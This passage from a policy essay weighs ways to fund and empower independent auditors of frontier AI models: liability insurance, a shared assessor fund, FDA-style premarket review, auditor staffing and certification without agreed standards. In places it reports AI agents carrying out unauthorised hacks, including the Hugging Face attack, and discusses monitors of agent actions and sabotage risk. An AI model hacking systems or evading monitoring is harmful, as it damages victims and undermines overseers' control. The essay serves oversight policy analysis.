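AI Frontiers proposes addressing the conflict of interest by requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that accepts weak evidence may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to check the developer carefully. Fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories for the same reason.

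A German example shows where this works well. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery, killing one person and injuring several. Koivula and Tlaie recount that more than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection bodies. A boiler explosion was a local disaster with an obvious cause, and the damage was small enough for an insurer to cover.

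Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to reward developers for good assessments, but they warn that AI risks may be global and affect many parts of society at once. The largest losses could be far more than any insurer can pay. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover, and a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The average cost to society is $100 million a year, but the insurer bears only $1 million of it, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million a year on preventing the disaster.

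Insurers also have little experience to base a price on. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be compatible with an annual risk of about 26%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Insurers would have more evidence about unauthorised hacking by AI agents, which has already happened several times. They could ask whether a developer isolates its test environments and monitors its agents, and charge more if it does not.

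Insurance also depends on liability. If a company hacked by an AI model can't prove in court that the developer is responsible, the developer's insurer doesn't have to pay and has less reason to examine the developer closely. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm from advanced AI.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that collects money from developers, then chooses and pays the assessors itself. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, rotate assessors after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

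If a shared fund paid the assessors, none of them would lose income by displeasing a developer, as with the central pool in Gujarat. But the fund alone would not provide Gujarat's back-checks or a regulator with the power to act on an honest report. If contributions were voluntary, developers could also stop paying after a few unfavourable reports.

Assessors would also still depend on developers for access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A fund can't relieve that pressure unless the law requires developers to admit whichever assessor the fund sends.

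Assessors need computing as well as access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 of AI model credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model METR used belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. A fund could buy the computing instead and choose another developer's model for the analysis. California's experts propose a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for a public computing service. That service might meet the same need if the state let auditors use it.

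### An FDA for AI

Under premarket review, a developer would have to convince a government agency before it could release a model. The agency would not depend on developers for business, and could demand every test result, including the failures. The FDA had a more accurate picture of antidepressants than doctors who read the journals because it had this access. An AI agency could also delay a model simply because the evidence was inadequate, whereas California's proposed shutdown power would require compelling evidence of imminent danger.

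In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found several problems with the comparison between AI and drug regulation. The "product" is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies may share the work of developing and using one model. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

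Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their filters, illustrate the first problem. An agency would have to decide whether approving one had any bearing on the other. It would also have to decide whether a new filter setting, a better software tool or another round of training required a new application. Developers might put off fixing a safeguard if every change required one, but if no change did, an approval could soon apply to a model that no longer existed.

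Approval before sale may also come too late, as the Hugging Face hack showed. Unlike a drug in a warehouse, an AI agent can do damage before it is sold, from inside the developer's own systems. An AI regulator would need to review the plans for training and internal use, much as the FDA reviews a company's trial plan before the first patient takes the drug.

Critics of licensing fear that premarket review would protect established companies. It could also cause long delays for useful models. METR spent eleven weeks on one question about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. At that pace, an agency that took five such questions one at a time would delay a model by more than a year. It could work on them in parallel if it had enough staff, but governments would be competing with private auditors and developers for the same experts.

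The UK AI Security Institute's record suggests that government evaluators can be very good at getting past filters and still set up a faulty test.

### Where the auditors would come from

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* pointed out that when Illinois legislators passed their bill, auditors had about a year and a half to build the expertise it will require. The audits may need relatively few people. Apollo Research plans to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work. One audit of that size a year at each of eight developers would take 16 person-years annually. Even audits ten times as large would need about 160 full-time auditors, far fewer than the 432 food investigators the FDA employed in 2024.

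The harder problem is finding people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies that make them. Many people with this knowledge work, or recently worked, for the developers. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often hold shares they can't sell for some time, and that an assessor may hope for a job at the company under review. A researcher who left OpenAI last spring with unsold shares may know where to look for problems there, but Illinois would probably bar that person from auditing the company. The same researcher could audit Anthropic if its security staff were willing to admit a competitor's former employee.

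Such rules are worth having, but they make the shortage worse at first. A state could ease it by training auditors itself, or by letting recent employees advise an audit team but not write its conclusions.

Accepting one audit for several purposes would also save work. SB 813 directs California officials to do this where practicable, and Mondaq suggests that companies may be able to reuse audits under existing standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Reuse makes sense when two laws require the same checks, but an audit of management procedures could confirm that a company has a process for testing filters without anyone sending a message to test them.

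AI can do some of the reading, as it did in the investigation at OpenAI, but auditors would then have to test whether it finds problems they have planted.

### What an auditor can certify without an agreed standard

California came close to setting its own standards for AI. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded its requirements. The legislature removed both sets of standards in August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed that change but still considered a state framework for verifiers premature.

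Under the current law, each auditor that applies to become an IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Two designated IVOs could therefore assess the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions. A developer free to choose between them would have good reason to pick the one with the easier test. BSA reasonably argues that the science is immature, but that is also a reason not to let developers choose the method by choosing the auditor.

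An auditor can still certify some facts without an agreed standard. For a safeguard claim, for example, the auditor can report that the biology filter checked every exchange on 14 listed routes in March, and describe its own search for unlisted routes. Readers can understand these findings without a theory of AI risk.

For a claim about what a model can do, the auditor could repeat some of the developer's test runs and confirm that all of them were disclosed, but could offer only an opinion on whether the scores show that the model is below a danger threshold. For a claim about how a model behaves, the auditor could check the monitoring records and give a reasoned opinion on the developer's argument. A certificate that the risk of sabotage is "very low" would imply that someone had measured the risk, which nobody knows how to do.

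AB 1405 will help a little by requiring every report on a covered audit to describe the audit's limitations. SB 813 also requires officials to state prominently that publishing criteria for IVOs does not mean the state endorses any model. Customers may not read that notice and may assume the state does endorse a model, just as many mistake a drug factory's FDA registration for approval.

A vague standard would help auditors little. The Accord's signatories have promised controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". If the standards due on January 31 require monitors to read every action by an agent with internet access, an auditor can count the actions the monitors missed. But if they require only "appropriate monitoring", an auditor may be able to confirm little more than that each company has a monitor.
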